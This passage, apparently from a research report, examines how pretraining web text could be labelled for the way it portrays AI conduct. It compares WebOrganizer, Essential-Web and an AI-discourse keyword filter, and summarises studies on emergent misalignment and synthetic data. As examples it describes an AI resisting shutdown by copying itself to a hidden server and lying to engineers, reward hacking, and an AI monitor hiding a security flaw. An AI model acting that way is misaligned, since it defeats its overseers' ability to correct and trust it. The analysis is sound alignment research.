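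With steering, toxicity was lowest at about 10% 4chan text and rose at higher percentages. Without steering, 4chan text made no useful difference against deliberate attacks. With strong steering, attacks succeeded 38.5% of the time on the model trained with 4chan text and 46% on the model trained without it, but with 200 attempts on each model, that difference could be chance.

Tice and colleagues see a similar pattern in their own results, where adding documents about well-behaved AIs improved alignment more than filtering out AI discourse did. The comparison is loose because Li, Chen and colleagues added bad examples rather than good ones. The misalignment documents are a closer parallel, since they also led to better behaviour after post-training if the model saw them throughout training and not just at the end. Tice and colleagues still think developers may need to filter out especially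 harmful examples of AI conduct, in cases where neither added documents nor post-training would address the misbehaviour.

Li, Chen and colleagues leave alignment-related features other than toxicity to future work, so researchers can't infer the best share of stories about treacherous AIs from the 10% figure. To find that share, they would first need a label that identifies such stories, and a toxicity score would miss those written in polite language.

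## Sorting web pages by topic and format

Labelling pages by topic and format could at least narrow the search for stories about AI, including the politely worded ones that a toxicity score misses. Two projects from 2025 label every page this way, whether or not it contains anything harmful: WebOrganizer, Wettig and colleagues' labelling system, and Essential-Web, a corpus of 24 trillion tokens from the company Essential AI.

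### How people and models drew up the categories

Wettig and colleagues wanted categories that people would recognise, each with a reasonable presence in the corpus, and few enough of them to give a quick picture of it. There were too many websites to use their names as categories. 200 billion tokens of web text came from 18,500 websites with more than 1,000 pages each and 14.7 million smaller ones.

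They began by looking for common themes in existing schemes, such as the crowd-sourced web directory curlie.org and the categories that Google uses for advertising. They then had Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, sort sample pages into draft categories, read the results and revised the definitions. After several rounds they had 24 topics and 24 formats:

- **Topics:** adult; art and design; crime and law; education and jobs; entertainment; fashion and beauty; finance and business; food and dining; games; hardware; health; history; home and hobbies; industrial; literature; politics; religion; science and technology; social life; software; software development; sports and fitness; transportation; travel.
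- **Formats:** about page (organisation); about page (personal); academic writing; audio transcript; comment section; content listing; creative writing; customer support; documentation; FAQ; knowledge article; legal notices; listicle; news article; news from an organisation; nonfiction writing; personal blog; product page; question-and-answer forum; spam and ads; structured data; truncated page; tutorial; user review.

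A page's topic is its subject matter, and its format covers its style, intent and venue. Each page gets one topic and one format. If a page has several topics, it gets the most prominent one.

Some revisions removed distinctions. Mathematics became part of science and technology, and recipes became tutorials. Wettig and colleagues merged comment sections with discussion forums because models had low confidence in choosing between them. This makes sense for a tool that relies on models to assign labels, but it would be a bad way to design a label for stance. A model may well have low confidence about whether a story portrays its scheming AI approvingly, and merging "approves" with "disapproves" would remove the distinction researchers want to study.

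Wettig and colleagues then trained one distilled classifier for topic and another for format. They trained each first on a million labels from a much smaller Llama model, then on 80,000 labels from the large one. The first stage improved accuracy most on the hardest categories, raising it from 74.1% to 80.5% for the format that the classifier got wrong most often.

Overall, the classifiers matched the large model's topic label on 93.5% of pages and its format label on 91.8%, counting only pages where the large model was at least 75% confident. Those were 86% of pages for topic and 79% for format, so the test left out many of the pages that fit several categories or none.

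### Measuring the overlap between labels

If most pages on a given topic had the same format, recording both would be a waste of effort. Wettig and colleagues measured the overlap with normalised mutual information:

NMI(T; F) = 2 × I(T; F) / (H(T) + H(F))

H(T) is the entropy of the topic label, which measures uncertainty about the topic of a random page. In bits, it is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the topic. H(F) is the same for format. I(T; F) is the mutual information, or how much knowing a page's topic reduces uncertainty about its format on average. The result is 0 if the two labels are independent and 1 if each determines the other.

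In a corpus where half the pages are about cooking and half about politics, and half are tutorials and half are news, the NMI is 1 if every cooking page is a tutorial and every politics page is news. If only 80% of the pages on each topic fit that pattern, the NMI is 0.28, and if only 50% do, it is 0.

The value for WebOrganizer's topics and formats was about 0.10. In the imaginary corpus, that would mean about 68% of cooking pages were tutorials and 68% of politics pages were news. Topic and format therefore mostly describe different properties of a page, apart from a few obvious pairs such as software development and documentation.

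NMI would be nearly useless for a label on AI conduct, because so few pages show any. In the hypothetical crawl of 1,000,000 pages described earlier, 1,200 pages show an AI behaving badly and 800 show one behaving well. A label with the values "bad", "good" and "none" would have an entropy of only about 0.02 bits, since almost every page would be "none". The topic label has about 4.4 bits. Mutual information can't exceed the smaller of the two entropies, so the NMI could be at most about 0.01, however closely AI conduct was tied to topic. A low score therefore wouldn't show that the new label added information beyond topic.

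Wettig and colleagues also used a score for single pairs of labels, which copes better with rare ones:

NPMI(t, f) = log[p(t, f) / (p(t) × p(f))] / log[1 / p(t, f)]

p(t, f) is the share of the corpus with both labels, and p(t) and p(f) are the shares with label t and label f. A score of 0 means no association. If all 1,200 pages with a misbehaving AI were about entertainment, which makes up 8.1% of WebOrganizer's corpus, the score for that pair would be 0.37. An auditor can use this score to check whether a conduct label merely repeats a topic label.

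### Essential-Web's twelve categories

*Essential-Web v1.0* gives a formal definition of a taxonomy as a finite set of categories:

T = {C₁, …, Cₖ}

Each category Cᵢ has its own finite list of permitted labels, Lᵢ. The annotation of a document *d* is then a list of pairs, one for each category:

T(d) = ((λ₁, μ₁), …, (λₖ, μₖ))

The first member of each pair, λᵢ, is the main label. The second, μᵢ, is an optional label for documents that fit two, and is ⊥ if there is none. A page on the history of medicine could have medicine as its main subject and history as its second. Essential AI's researchers fixed all the categories and labels in advance so that a single classifier could assign them.

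They labelled 23.6 billion documents in twelve categories, which fall into five groups.

| Group | Categories | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Three levels of a library-style decimal code | For example, 5 for science, 51 for mathematics and 512 for algebra |
| Cognitive level | Cognitive process; knowledge domain | The thinking an author demonstrates, from remembering to creating, and the kind of knowledge used |
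| Document type | Two separate lists of page types | One list made by Essential AI, and WebOrganizer's 24 formats |
| Quality | Reasoning depth; technical correctness; education level | How much reasoning a page contains, how accurate it is and how much schooling a reader needs |
| Extraction errors | Extraction artifacts; missing content | Leftover code, broken formulas, cut-off text and similar faults |

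Reasoning depth is somewhat relevant to AI dispositions. Kutasov and colleagues found that transcripts in which an assistant reasoned about its values changed a model's behaviour more than transcripts that showed only the assistant's conduct. Filtering for deep reasoning might help find text in which an assistant reasons about its values, but would also return mathematical proofs and legal analysis.

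Essential AI's own list of page types includes "Machine-Generated", and the examples given for it are garbled text and "lorem ipsum" placeholder text. Readers could easily mistake the label for a way to find chatbot transcripts.

The formal definition allows a thirteenth category for AI conduct. With two labels, a story in which one AI is honest and another lies could be marked both "honest" and "deceptive". But the labels apply to the whole document, so they would not show which AI did what, or which one the story presents as admirable.

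### Five criteria for a good taxonomy

Essential AI's researchers set five criteria for their taxonomy and tested each one.

| Criterion | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonality | Each category adds information that the others lack | NMI between categories, which averaged about 0.09 |
| Expressivity | Combinations of labels can pick out many different kinds of text | Recall on websites known to be about mathematics or programming |
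| Correctness | Annotators agree on labels far more often than by chance | Agreement with two leading models |
| Efficiency | A classifier can label billions of pages | Pages labelled per second |
| Effectiveness | The labels help to select data that improves a model | Scores in mathematics, code, medicine and STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) |

The expressivity test gets around the difficulty of measuring recall by using sites whose topic is already known. The researchers chose 42 websites, such as an encyclopaedia of mathematics, where they judged at least 90% of the text to be mathematical. Of those sites' pages, 97.6% had the code for mathematics, compared with only 0.52% of all pages. An auditor could do the same with forums about AI safety, but the result would probably overstate recall, because a page on a specialist site is easier to classify than a family blog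 that mentions a robot's lie halfway through.

For correctness, *Essential-Web v1.0* uses a version of Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is how often two annotators agree, and Pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. Two annotators count as agreeing if they share at least one label. The reference annotators were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On random pages, the final classifier's agreement score averaged 0.71 across the twelve categories. The score was 0.88 for the first level of the subject code, 0.81 for the second and 0.63 for the third, so the most specific subject labels are the least reliable.

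Kappa, which adjusts agreement for chance, can mislead when nearly all pages share a label. On education level, the final classifier agreed with the reference models 98% of the time, up from 96% for the larger model it had learned from. Yet kappa fell from 0.88 to 0.79 because agreement by chance had risen from 72% to 91%. A label for AI conduct would be a far more extreme case, since almost every page would be labeled "none". Annotators should test it on pages that mention AI, where "none" would be less dominant.

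Using models as reference annotators also calls for some caution. Six people labelled 1,150 documents in four of the categories. Average kappa ranged from 0.38 to 0.54 between two people who labelled the same documents, and from 0.48 to 0.74 between a person and a model. Each person agreed more with the models than with the other people, and Essential AI's researchers took this as a reason to rely on models.

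The two models in that comparison agreed with each other even more, at 0.81. They may both be careful annotators, or they may have learned similar habits from similar training text. Shared habits do little harm when models judge whether a page is about algebra, but they could matter much more when models judge whether an AI in a story was right to disobey. Agreement between two models would not reveal this problem.

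### Where artificial intelligence falls

WebOrganizer has no topic for AI. Its "software" topic is about using software and the internet, "software development" includes algorithms and coding, and "science and technology" includes engineering. It puts films under "entertainment" and social issues under "politics". Any of these could be the main topic of a page about AI, depending on what else the page discusses.

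Philosophy falls under the literature topic, along with linguistics and literary criticism. An essay on whether a machine can have duties could therefore get the same topic label as a study of Jane Austen.

Stories, on the other hand, usually don't fall under literature, because Wettig and colleagues classify literary text by its contents. They told the labelling model to put a book excerpt about a first date under social life, and a story about a first date with an android presumably belongs there too. To find fiction, an auditor would have to use the creative writing format, which makes up 1.9% of the corpus, or about 3.8 billion tokens. That is much less text to search, but it also includes poems and song lyrics, and the topic labels would not separate the stories about AI from the rest.

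Essential-Web seems to have a code for AI, though it takes some work to identify. Its subject codes come from the Free Decimal Correspondence, a public-domain list modelled on the Dewey Decimal system. According to Everybody's Libraries' *About the Free Decimal Correspondence*, its creator, John Mark Ockerbloom, started from Dewey's 1922 edition and added newer subjects such as computer science. The list is meant to use the same numbers as modern Dewey for similar subjects, but it omits many of them. Its latest release dates from August 2010.

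The Dewey Decimal Classification has long placed AI under 006.3. The Library of Congress cataloguing data in Trappl's *Impacts of artificial intelligence* (1986) list that number. Essential-Web's third-level code for AI is therefore most likely 006.

*Essential-Web v1.0* recommends browsing the codes on LibraryThing, a website for cataloguing books whose number system is based partly on Ockerbloom's. LibraryThing's *MDS 001.6424* describes 006 as special computer methods, including AI, barcoding, virtual reality, web design and social media. It also describes 005 as "Artificial Intelligence/Virtual Reality", but Essential AI's researchers use 005 for software development. An auditor should read a sample of pages with each code before treating either as the code for AI.

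Even if 006 is the right code, it groups research on deceptive AI with guides to barcode scanners. It belongs to the third level, where agreement was only 0.63. A novel about an android could have a literature code as its main subject, with 006 second or missing, and 006 doesn't indicate whether the android is loyal.

Essential AI's own selections could easily exclude text about AI. For its largest code dataset, it kept pages whose main subject was 004 (computer science), 005 or 51 (mathematics), so a programming guide with 006 as its main subject would not qualify.

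### Why neither scheme records AI conduct

Wettig and colleagues wanted few categories, each covering a reasonable share of the corpus. Their smallest topic, adult content, makes up 1.1% of the corpus, and their smallest format, FAQ, makes up 0.4%. Pages that portray an AI's conduct made up 0.2% of the hypothetical crawl, so a category for them would be smaller than any in WebOrganizer, and separate categories for loyal and treacherous AIs would be smaller still.

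AI might have met this rule as a topic. Tice and colleagues' keyword filter flagged 9.3% of their pretraining documents, while WebOrganizer's largest topic, entertainment, makes up 8.1% of its corpus. The figures are not directly comparable, because a keyword filter also catches passing mentions that a topic label would not reflect. But AI was probably common enough to consider, even in web text that almost entirely predates ChatGPT.

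A category can be very rare and still get a label. Mathematics makes up less than 0.5% of Common Crawl, yet *Essential-Web v1.0* tests how well its labels find mathematical text, because such text helps models to reason. The researchers chose their test subjects for their value in training capable models, and text about AI conduct has no obvious value of that kind.

They state that a taxonomy matters only if it improves a model's performance. To test theirs, they trained models with 2.3 billion parameters on 320 billion tokens, then on 80 billion tokens selected with the labels. On school mathematics problems, the better of their two selections scored 22.4%, compared with 26.4% for a dataset built with specialised tools. On computer science exam questions, their best selection scored 47.0%, compared with 27.7% for the specialised dataset. On STEM questions, it scored 34.5%, compared with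 27.7% for DCLM. These tests would have shown no benefit from a label that only made a model more honest.

Wettig and colleagues measured usefulness in a similar way. They trained 512 very small models, each on a different mix of topics, and fitted a statistical model to predict how well a model trained on a given mix would do on two tests. MMLU consists largely of exam questions, and HellaSwag tests common sense. They then searched for the mix with the best predicted results on both tests. They repeated the process for formats, with another 512 models.

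| Topic or format | Share of the corpus | Share in the best predicted mix |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 4.1% | 25.5% |
| Tutorials | 3.6% | 20.3% |
| Entertainment | 8.1% | 3.7% |
| Audio transcripts | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 0.3% |

Training a larger model on this mix raised its average score on nine tasks from 51.6% to 54.6%. The mix would also remove about five-sixths of the fiction and nearly all the interviews and film transcripts. This could eliminate much of the text that shows characters lying, confessing or keeping promises, and neither test would detect the loss. Researchers could instead use the same search to find the mix that produces the most honest model, if models that small have measurable dispositions.

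Both projects' classifiers receive only part of a very long text, which would also make a conduct label less reliable. When a page has more than 30,000 characters, Essential AI's classifier receives only the first 10,000, the last 10,000 and a random 10,000 from the middle. WebOrganizer's classifiers can take in at most 8,192 tokens. A few pages are normally enough to identify a text as a novel, but they may not be enough to show that a seemingly helpful AI character has been lying.

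### Whether clustering would find stance

Instead of designing categories, researchers can let a program group similar pages, in the hope that useful categories emerge. Wettig and colleagues tried this with k-means clustering. A model first turns each page into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar texts have similar numbers. The program places a fixed number of centres among the embeddings and assigns each page to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its pages and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

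"Organize the Web" compares 24 clusters of web pages with its own topic and format labels. The normalized mutual information was 0.46 for topics but only 0.13 for formats, and using 576 clusters changed these values by no more than 0.03. The clusters therefore largely matched topics and mostly missed formats, even though people can easily tell a recipe from a restaurant review.

Stance would probably be harder to identify than format. Formats leave clear traces in the text, such as numbered steps in a tutorial or usernames in a forum, but the two hypothetical stories about an AI facing shutdown might differ in only a few sentences.

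The clusters are also too large to separate the different ways AIs behave in the text. The corpus has 200 billion tokens in 576 clusters, an average of about 350 million tokens each. If 0.2% of the text portrays an AI's conduct, that text would fill little more than one average cluster. Even if the program had gathered it all in one place, portrayals of loyal and treacherous AIs would be grouped together.

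Clustering only the pages about AI would solve the size problem, but the clusters would probably still follow subject matter, with self-driving cars in one, chess programs in another and killer robots in a third. Some clusters would be more pessimistic than others, so they might seem to separate pages by stance. To check, an auditor could label a sample of pages by hand and test whether the clusters still predict stance among pages that share a subject and format.

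A more promising approach might be to have a language model write one sentence about what the AI in each text does and how the text judges it, then cluster those sentences instead of the pages. This would mostly remove settings such as the ship, the hospital and the chess tournament, so that texts were grouped by the AI's conduct. But the clusters would depend on how well the model understood each story, and someone would have to decide beforehand that conduct and judgement were worth describing.

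## Labels that separate texts about AI behaviour

An auditor who already has a page's topic, format and toxicity score might hope that the combination reveals how the page portrays an AI, even if no single label does. Six invented texts can test this:

- a news report about a bank's chatbot that tells customers it has filed their complaints when it has filed none
- the earlier hypothetical story in which an AI facing shutdown copies itself to a hidden server and lies about it
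- its twin, in which the AI helps the engineers shut it down
- an essay by a researcher who predicts that future AI systems will deceive their developers
- a transcript in which a student asks an assistant for a fake doctor's note to get out of an exam, and it politely refuses
- a short story about a courteous bookkeeper who steals from an employer and lies to the auditors

### The six texts under existing labels

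The labels in this table come from applying the published definitions by hand. The classifiers might assign different labels, especially when a text fits two categories.

| Text | WebOrganizer topic | WebOrganizer format | Essential-Web subject, first level | Toxic sentences | Safety score (Maini and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News report | Software | News article | Computing | None | 0 |
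| Story, AI resists | Science and technology | Creative writing | Literature | None | 0 |
| Story, AI accepts | Science and technology | Creative writing | Literature | None | 0 |
| Essay | Science and technology | Nonfiction writing | Computing | None | 0 |
| Transcript | Education and jobs | Question-and-answer forum | Social sciences | None | Above 0 |
| Embezzler story | Crime and law | Creative writing | Literature | None | Above 0 |

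The twin stories have identical labels, and their sources, dates and quality scores could match too.

The safety score is the label most likely to separate these texts, because a strict rater might treat the escaping AI's secret copy as hacking and score that story above 0. But this would group that story with the one about the assistant that refuses to forge a doctor's note, because the score reflects whether a text mentions something illegal, not whether the AI does it.

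The transcript fits the existing labels worst. WebOrganizer has no format for chatbot conversations, and the nearest one also covers people answering each other's questions. The transcript's topic label depends on what the student asks for, not on how the assistant behaves. If the student had asked for help with tax fraud, the same polite refusal would probably fall under finance and business.

### When existing labels are enough

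Conditional entropy gives a way to test whether a new label is needed. Let L be all the existing labels on a document and A the property of interest, such as whether the AI resists or accepts shutdown. The existing labels suffice for A only if

H(A | L) ≈ 0

where

H(A | L) = − Σ p(l) Σ p(a | l) log₂ p(a | l)

The outer sum runs over the combinations of existing labels, and the inner sum runs over the possible values of A. The result is the average uncertainty about A, in bits, that remains once the existing labels are known. If it is zero, those labels determine A, so a new label for A would be redundant.

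For the twin stories, the labels leave two equally likely possibilities:

H(A | L) = −(½ log₂ ½ + ½ log₂ ½) = 1 bit

The uncertainty without any labels is also 1 bit, so the existing labels provide no information about which story is which.

Tice and colleagues produced near-twin stories on a large scale. For each test question based on an article, they generated an average of 2,780 documents in which an AI chooses the misaligned action and 2,815 in which it chooses the aligned one. Both sets include research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, science fiction and film summaries. If the formats occur in similar proportions in each set, knowing a document's scenario and format would still leave almost 1 bit of uncertainty about which action the AI chose. The two sets had very different effects on the models trained on them.

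Ordinary web pages are less evenly balanced, so existing labels should help a little. The hypothetical crawl had 1,200 pages with a misbehaving AI and 800 with a well-behaved one, which gives an uncertainty of 0.97 bits. Suppose half of these 2,000 pages are creative writing, of which 700 show bad conduct and 300 good, and the other half are split evenly. Knowing whether a page is creative writing reduces the uncertainty to 0.94 bits, or by about 3%. An auditor who knew this could still do no better than guessing "bad" every time, which would be right for 60% of the pages.

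One way to get a misleadingly low result is to calculate H(A | L) over a whole corpus. AI conduct is so rare there that H(A | L) stays close to zero, as does NMI. An auditor should therefore use only pages that portray an AI's conduct.

The other mistake is to use too few pages. *Essential-Web v1.0* reports 14.1 million different combinations of main labels across its 23.6 billion documents, or 1.2 billion if the optional second labels are included. In a sample of 2,000 pages about AI, many would have a combination that no other page shares. The labels would then seem to determine the AI's conduct perfectly, just as a unique number for each page would. An auditor can avoid this by learning the relationship between labels and conduct on half of the sample and testing it on the other half.

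Some evidence from a real corpus suggests that topic labels miss properties of text that matter for dispositions. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studied four open models with sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into many features. Strengthening some of these features made a well-behaved model misbehave, in one case in 62% of its answers. They then ranked a million web documents from Dolma 3, the pretraining corpus of Olmo 3, by how strongly each document activated the features that caused misbehaviour.

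The sample drew equally on WebOrganizer's 24 topics, so each topic made up about 4% of it. Features linked to villains and domination were concentrated in a few topics. Features linked to sarcasm and mockery were spread widely, and for some of them no topic supplied more than 10% of the thousand documents where the feature was strongest. Topic labels would therefore hardly help to find mockery, though they would help to find text about villains.

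### Six missing fields

New labels would have to record four differences between the sample texts. The first is what the AI does, which separates the twins. The second is whether the liar is an AI, which separates the escaping AI from the embezzler, since both lie to the people who check on them. The third is whether the deception has happened, as in the news report, or is predicted, as in the essay. The fourth is whether an AI speaks for itself, as in the transcript, or is described by a journalist, as in the news report.

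The labels need one more field, to record how a text judges the AI's conduct. In another version of the escape story, the AI could copy itself and lie as before, but the narrator would celebrate its freedom instead of condemning what it did.

These comparisons suggest six fields. The table shows their values for the sample texts, and the last row gives the kind of support for each field.

| Text | Concerns an AI? | Presented as | What the AI does | Presented as good or bad | Who speaks | Human conduct of the same kind |
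|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News report | Yes | Real | Deceives customers | Bad | Journalist | None |
| Story, AI resists | Yes | Fiction | Resists shutdown and deceives engineers | Bad | Narrator | None |
| Story, AI accepts | Yes | Fiction | Accepts shutdown | Good | Narrator | None |
| Essay | Yes | Forecast | Deceives developers | Bad | Essayist | None |
| Transcript | Yes | Real | Refuses to help with a forgery | No judgement | User and AI | None |
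| Embezzler story | No | Fiction | Not applicable | Bad | Narrator | Deceives auditors |
| *Support for the field* | *Experiment* | *Argument* | *Experiment* | *Argument* | *Partly experiment* | *Experiment* |

The fields for **whether the text concerns an AI** and **what the AI does** have the most direct support, because removing text about AI and changing the AI's conduct in synthetic documents both changed models' answers. But OpenAI found that the difference between the effects of good and bad conduct mostly disappeared on tests unlike the documents. The conduct field may therefore predict a model's answers to questions about AI dilemmas much better than its behaviour in a long coding task. The conduct field should also record whether the text gives the AI's reasons, since Kutasov and colleagues found that transcripts with reasons had a larger effect.

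**Whether the text is real, fictional or a forecast.** The available evidence suggests that a model may learn as much about its own likely conduct from a novel as from a news report. In *Epistemic Goggles*, Penman (2026) trained a small model on documents with invented claims, such as that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Each document began and ended with a strongly worded note that its contents were untrue. Across four later tests, the model identified the claims as fictional about 9% of the time on average, compared with about 15% without the notes, so the warnings did not help.

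Penman's experiment concerned facts and used fine-tuning on many documents that repeated the same claims. Pretraining text is far more varied, and a novel contains signs throughout that it is fiction, not only in a note at each end. Penman also cites earlier work in which models gave more weight to reliable-looking sources. The field is still worth recording, mainly so that researchers can find out whether it matters.

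The label should describe what a text is presented as, whether or not its content is true. For example, one of the synthetic documents that OpenAI reprints is a news feature about an AI monitor that doesn't report a security flaw. The events are invented, but a model can't tell that from the format.

**Whether the text approves of the conduct.** No experiment described so far has kept an AI's conduct the same and varied only whether the text approves of it. A related result suggests that disapproval may have little effect. Penman reports that when Mayne and colleagues fine-tuned a model on examples of misbehaviour labelled as forbidden, the model adopted the behaviour almost as often as one trained on the same examples without the label. If pretraining works the same way, a novel that condemns its treacherous AI could do as much harm as one that admires it.

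Stance also covers whether a text presents the conduct as expected or surprising, and the evidence for this part is somewhat better. Hu and colleagues' documents described Claude as reward hacking often in one set and never in the other, so the two sets differed in what a reader would expect of Claude. An auditor should record expectation separately from approval, since the sample essay presents deception as both bad and likely.

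One label could record who speaks in a text. Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned three models on human-written documents that strongly activated the harmful features, each placed after a made-up user request. At most 4.6% of the answers were misaligned, and in that case 32% were incoherent. When the models were instead trained on requests and replies that a language model wrote from the same documents, up to 10.4% of answers were misaligned, with fewer than 10% incoherent. Replies based on random documents had a smaller effect, so the subject matter contributed too.

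The new replies had both an assistant's voice and a language model's typical wording, and the experiment did not separate the effects of the two. The results still suggest that an assistant's reply may influence a model more than an essay with the same content. They are also evidence against treating every web page about a villain as dangerous.

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person comments in the assistant's voice into pretraining documents, each after the marker that later introduces the assistant's replies. On dilemmas that the training did not cover, models that saw the comments throughout pretraining chose the risky option less often than models that saw them only near the end. The difference was about 19 percentage points for a model with three billion parameters. Minder and colleagues did not test third-person comments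 with the same content, so the result doesn't show how much the first-person voice contributed.

**Whether a human displays the same conduct.** *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories with only human characters. In most of them, one character politely asks another for advice and gets good advice. In 100 of them (1.7%), the person asking becomes insulting, and the helper responds with subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone.

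The researchers then tested the model in ordinary conversations about subjects such as medicine, cooking and home safety. It gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user became rude and in none where the user stayed polite. A model trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice to rude users 0.9% of the time. The stories contained no AI, so a keyword filter that removes AI discourse would have kept all of them.

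The model also copied some characters more than others. The researchers gave helpful and dismissive characters different harmless quirks, such as suddenly mentioning bees or crows, and the assistant mostly picked up the helpful characters' quirk. If this "affinity effect", as they call it, holds for web text, the courteous bookkeeper in the sample story might influence an assistant more than a violent bank robber would. The field should therefore record both what a character does and how much it resembles an assistant.

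Resemblance may be difficult to label, though, because it can depend on details that few annotators would think to record. In another experiment, the assistant adopted more from characters affiliated with universities such as Yale or Cambridge than from otherwise identical characters affiliated with less prestigious universities.

A label for conduct can also miss traits that a story only implies. In one set of stories, a helper gives good advice about spreadsheets, but hesitant gestures suggest that the helper dislikes the task. An annotator labelling only the helper's conduct would have written "helps a colleague". After training on these stories, a model chose spreadsheet tasks less often.

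All of these stories reached the model as replies to a user who had asked for a story, and they were much more concentrated than on the web. They show that portrayals of humans can change an assistant, but not how large the effect is in a normal pretraining corpus.

### Tice and colleagues' keyword filter

The closest existing scheme for labelling AI discourse is the keyword filter that Tice and colleagues built for their filtered model. It uses 685 terms in nine groups.

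| Group | Terms | Examples | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent entities | 128 | "ai", "robot" | Two-stage |
| Negative verbs | 172 | "kills", "deceives" | Two-stage |
| Negative adjectives | 112 | "dangerous", "evil" | Two-stage |
| Negative nouns | 19 | "goals", "consciousness" | Two-stage |
| Terms for existential risk | 33 | "extinction" | Two-stage |
| Fictional AIs | 32 | "HAL 9000", "Skynet" | Instant |
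| AI safety organisations | 29 | "MIRI", "Redwood Research" | Instant |
| AI companies | 9 | "OpenAI", "DeepMind" | Instant |
| General AI terms | 151 | "LLM", "transformer" | Instant |

The instant rule flags a document if it contains a single term from the rule's list. The two-stage rule requires both a term for an intelligent entity and a term from another two-stage group. Most flagged documents met the two-stage rule.

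To develop the filter, Tice and colleagues labelled 529 documents in four classes: text unrelated to AI, neutral text about AI, text about misaligned AI, and a few examples of text about well-behaved AI. The misaligned AI class had 230 documents and also covered other intelligent non-human beings in conflict with people. The filter had to flag all 230 while removing less than 10% of the training data. The final version removed 9.30% of the pretraining data.

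Full recall on these 230 documents does not imply full recall on the web, because Tice and colleagues chose the terms to achieve it. Most of the labelled documents also came from collections of writing about AI safety and pages that mention science fiction, where such terms are common. Stories from elsewhere might contain none of the 685 terms.

Tice and colleagues accepted false positives because they wanted a corpus with almost no AI discourse in it. Some of their example terms could cause such errors. "Transformer", for instance, can mean a type of neural network or a piece of electrical equipment. A web page listing a school robotics club's goals for the year would meet the two-stage rule, since "robot" and "goals" are both on the list. The two words can appear anywhere in the document, so false positives are most likely in long pages, as with C4's blocklist.

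Other flagged pages are about AI but do not describe how an AI behaves. In one, a writer praises AI for helping to diagnose cancer, calls it "dangerous snake oil" when misused, and lists six kinds of AI that ethical developers should avoid. The quoted passage is advice to developers and does not describe an AI deceiving or obeying anyone.

The filter cannot measure stance because it ignores how the words relate to each other. These three sentences would all meet the two-stage rule:

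- "The AI deceives the crew."
- "The AI never deceives the crew."
- "The captain deceives the AI."

The filter would flag the sample news report, the essay and the story in which the AI resists. It would probably also flag the story in which the AI accepts shutdown, since one word such as "dangerous" anywhere in the text would be enough. It would not flag the text about the embezzler. Whether it flagged the transcript would depend on whether the assistant mentioned its developer or called itself a language model. In terms of the six fields, the filter roughly tests whether a text concerns an AI.

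The 529 hand labels are more useful than the filter for studying stance, because the twin stories would get different labels. However, the news report, the escape story and the essay would all get the same label, although one describes a real event, one is fiction and one is a forecast. The labels also combine an AI's conduct with a verdict on it. An AI that disobeys a general's order to bomb a village resists human control, but many people would call its conduct good. With only four classes, an annotator would have to choose between "misaligned" and "well-behaved". Separate fields could record that the AI disobeys an order, protects civilians and has the narrator's approval.

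The hand labels also cannot show how common each kind of portrayal is, because Tice and colleagues selected the documents partly for their subject. They describe natural examples of well-behaved AI as rare, but measuring how rare would require a random sample.

### Precedents for labelling politics and values

No later study appears to have published labels for how web pages portray AI. But researchers have recently labelled large collections of text for political stance and moral values, a task with many of the same difficulties.

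*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) is the closest precedent. The researchers drew random samples from the training data of three open models, including up to 500,000 documents from Dolma 3 and 200,000 from the Pile. Two language models sorted the documents into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral. Another labelled each document's stance on eight policy issues, such as migration and environmental protection.

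On average, 5.4% of the pretraining documents had a political leaning, and left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every corpus. Ceron and colleagues then gave each corpus a score for each issue:

stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

S is the number of documents that support a policy, and O is the number that oppose it. The score runs from −1 to 1. A similar score for AI conduct would be −0.2 if 800 pages showed good behaviour and 1,200 showed bad behaviour.

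Ceron and colleagues also asked the models about 239 political statements and compared the answers with the corpora. A model's stances had an average correlation of 0.88 with those in its training data, though each correlation was based on only eight issues. The researchers point out that this doesn't show that the training data caused the models' stances. The stances of the four pretraining corpora also correlated with each other, at 0.96 on average, so a model would probably appear to match even a corpus it had never seen. A study of stances towards AI would have the same problem if all web corpora portray AI in much the same way, and would need to change the training text experimentally.

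The classifier also made uneven mistakes. On a test set of news articles, it found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, and often labelled the rest neutral. Similarly, an AI stance classifier that recognised condemnation more easily than quiet approval would make a corpus look more hostile to AI than it is.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* shows that annotation can be done on a much larger scale. Minder and colleagues ran Maini and colleagues' safety classifier on about 500 million documents from Dolma 3. They selected every document that scored 3 or higher, plus a similar amount of harmless text, 51.4 million documents in total. For each document, a language model wrote the kind of first-person comment described earlier, based on a written constitution and citing the relevant articles. The comments averaged 53 tokens.

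These comments state what an ideal assistant should think about a text, which can differ from what the text itself conveys. If a story celebrates an AI's escape, the comment may condemn it. The model also saw only the part of each document before a randomly chosen point, so it could praise a helpful character who turns out on the final page to be a liar. It would need to read to the end to label the text's own judgement. But the project shows that a research team can afford to have a language model write a sentence or two about each of tens of millions of documents.

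*The Moralization Corpus* (2025) uses a more detailed scheme on much shorter texts. Its passages come from large German corpora and web text in other languages, which were searched for words that often signal a moral argument. Annotators marked the moral values each passage appeals to (such as fairness or loyalty), any explicit demands, and the protagonists, which together form what the paper calls a moralization frame.

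Essential-Web's document labels could not show which AI in a story did what. A frame that links values to protagonists could overcome this limit by connecting a lie to the AI that told it and to the narrator's disapproval. The search method behind such frames would transfer less well, because a list of moral words would miss a story in which only the plot conveys disapproval.

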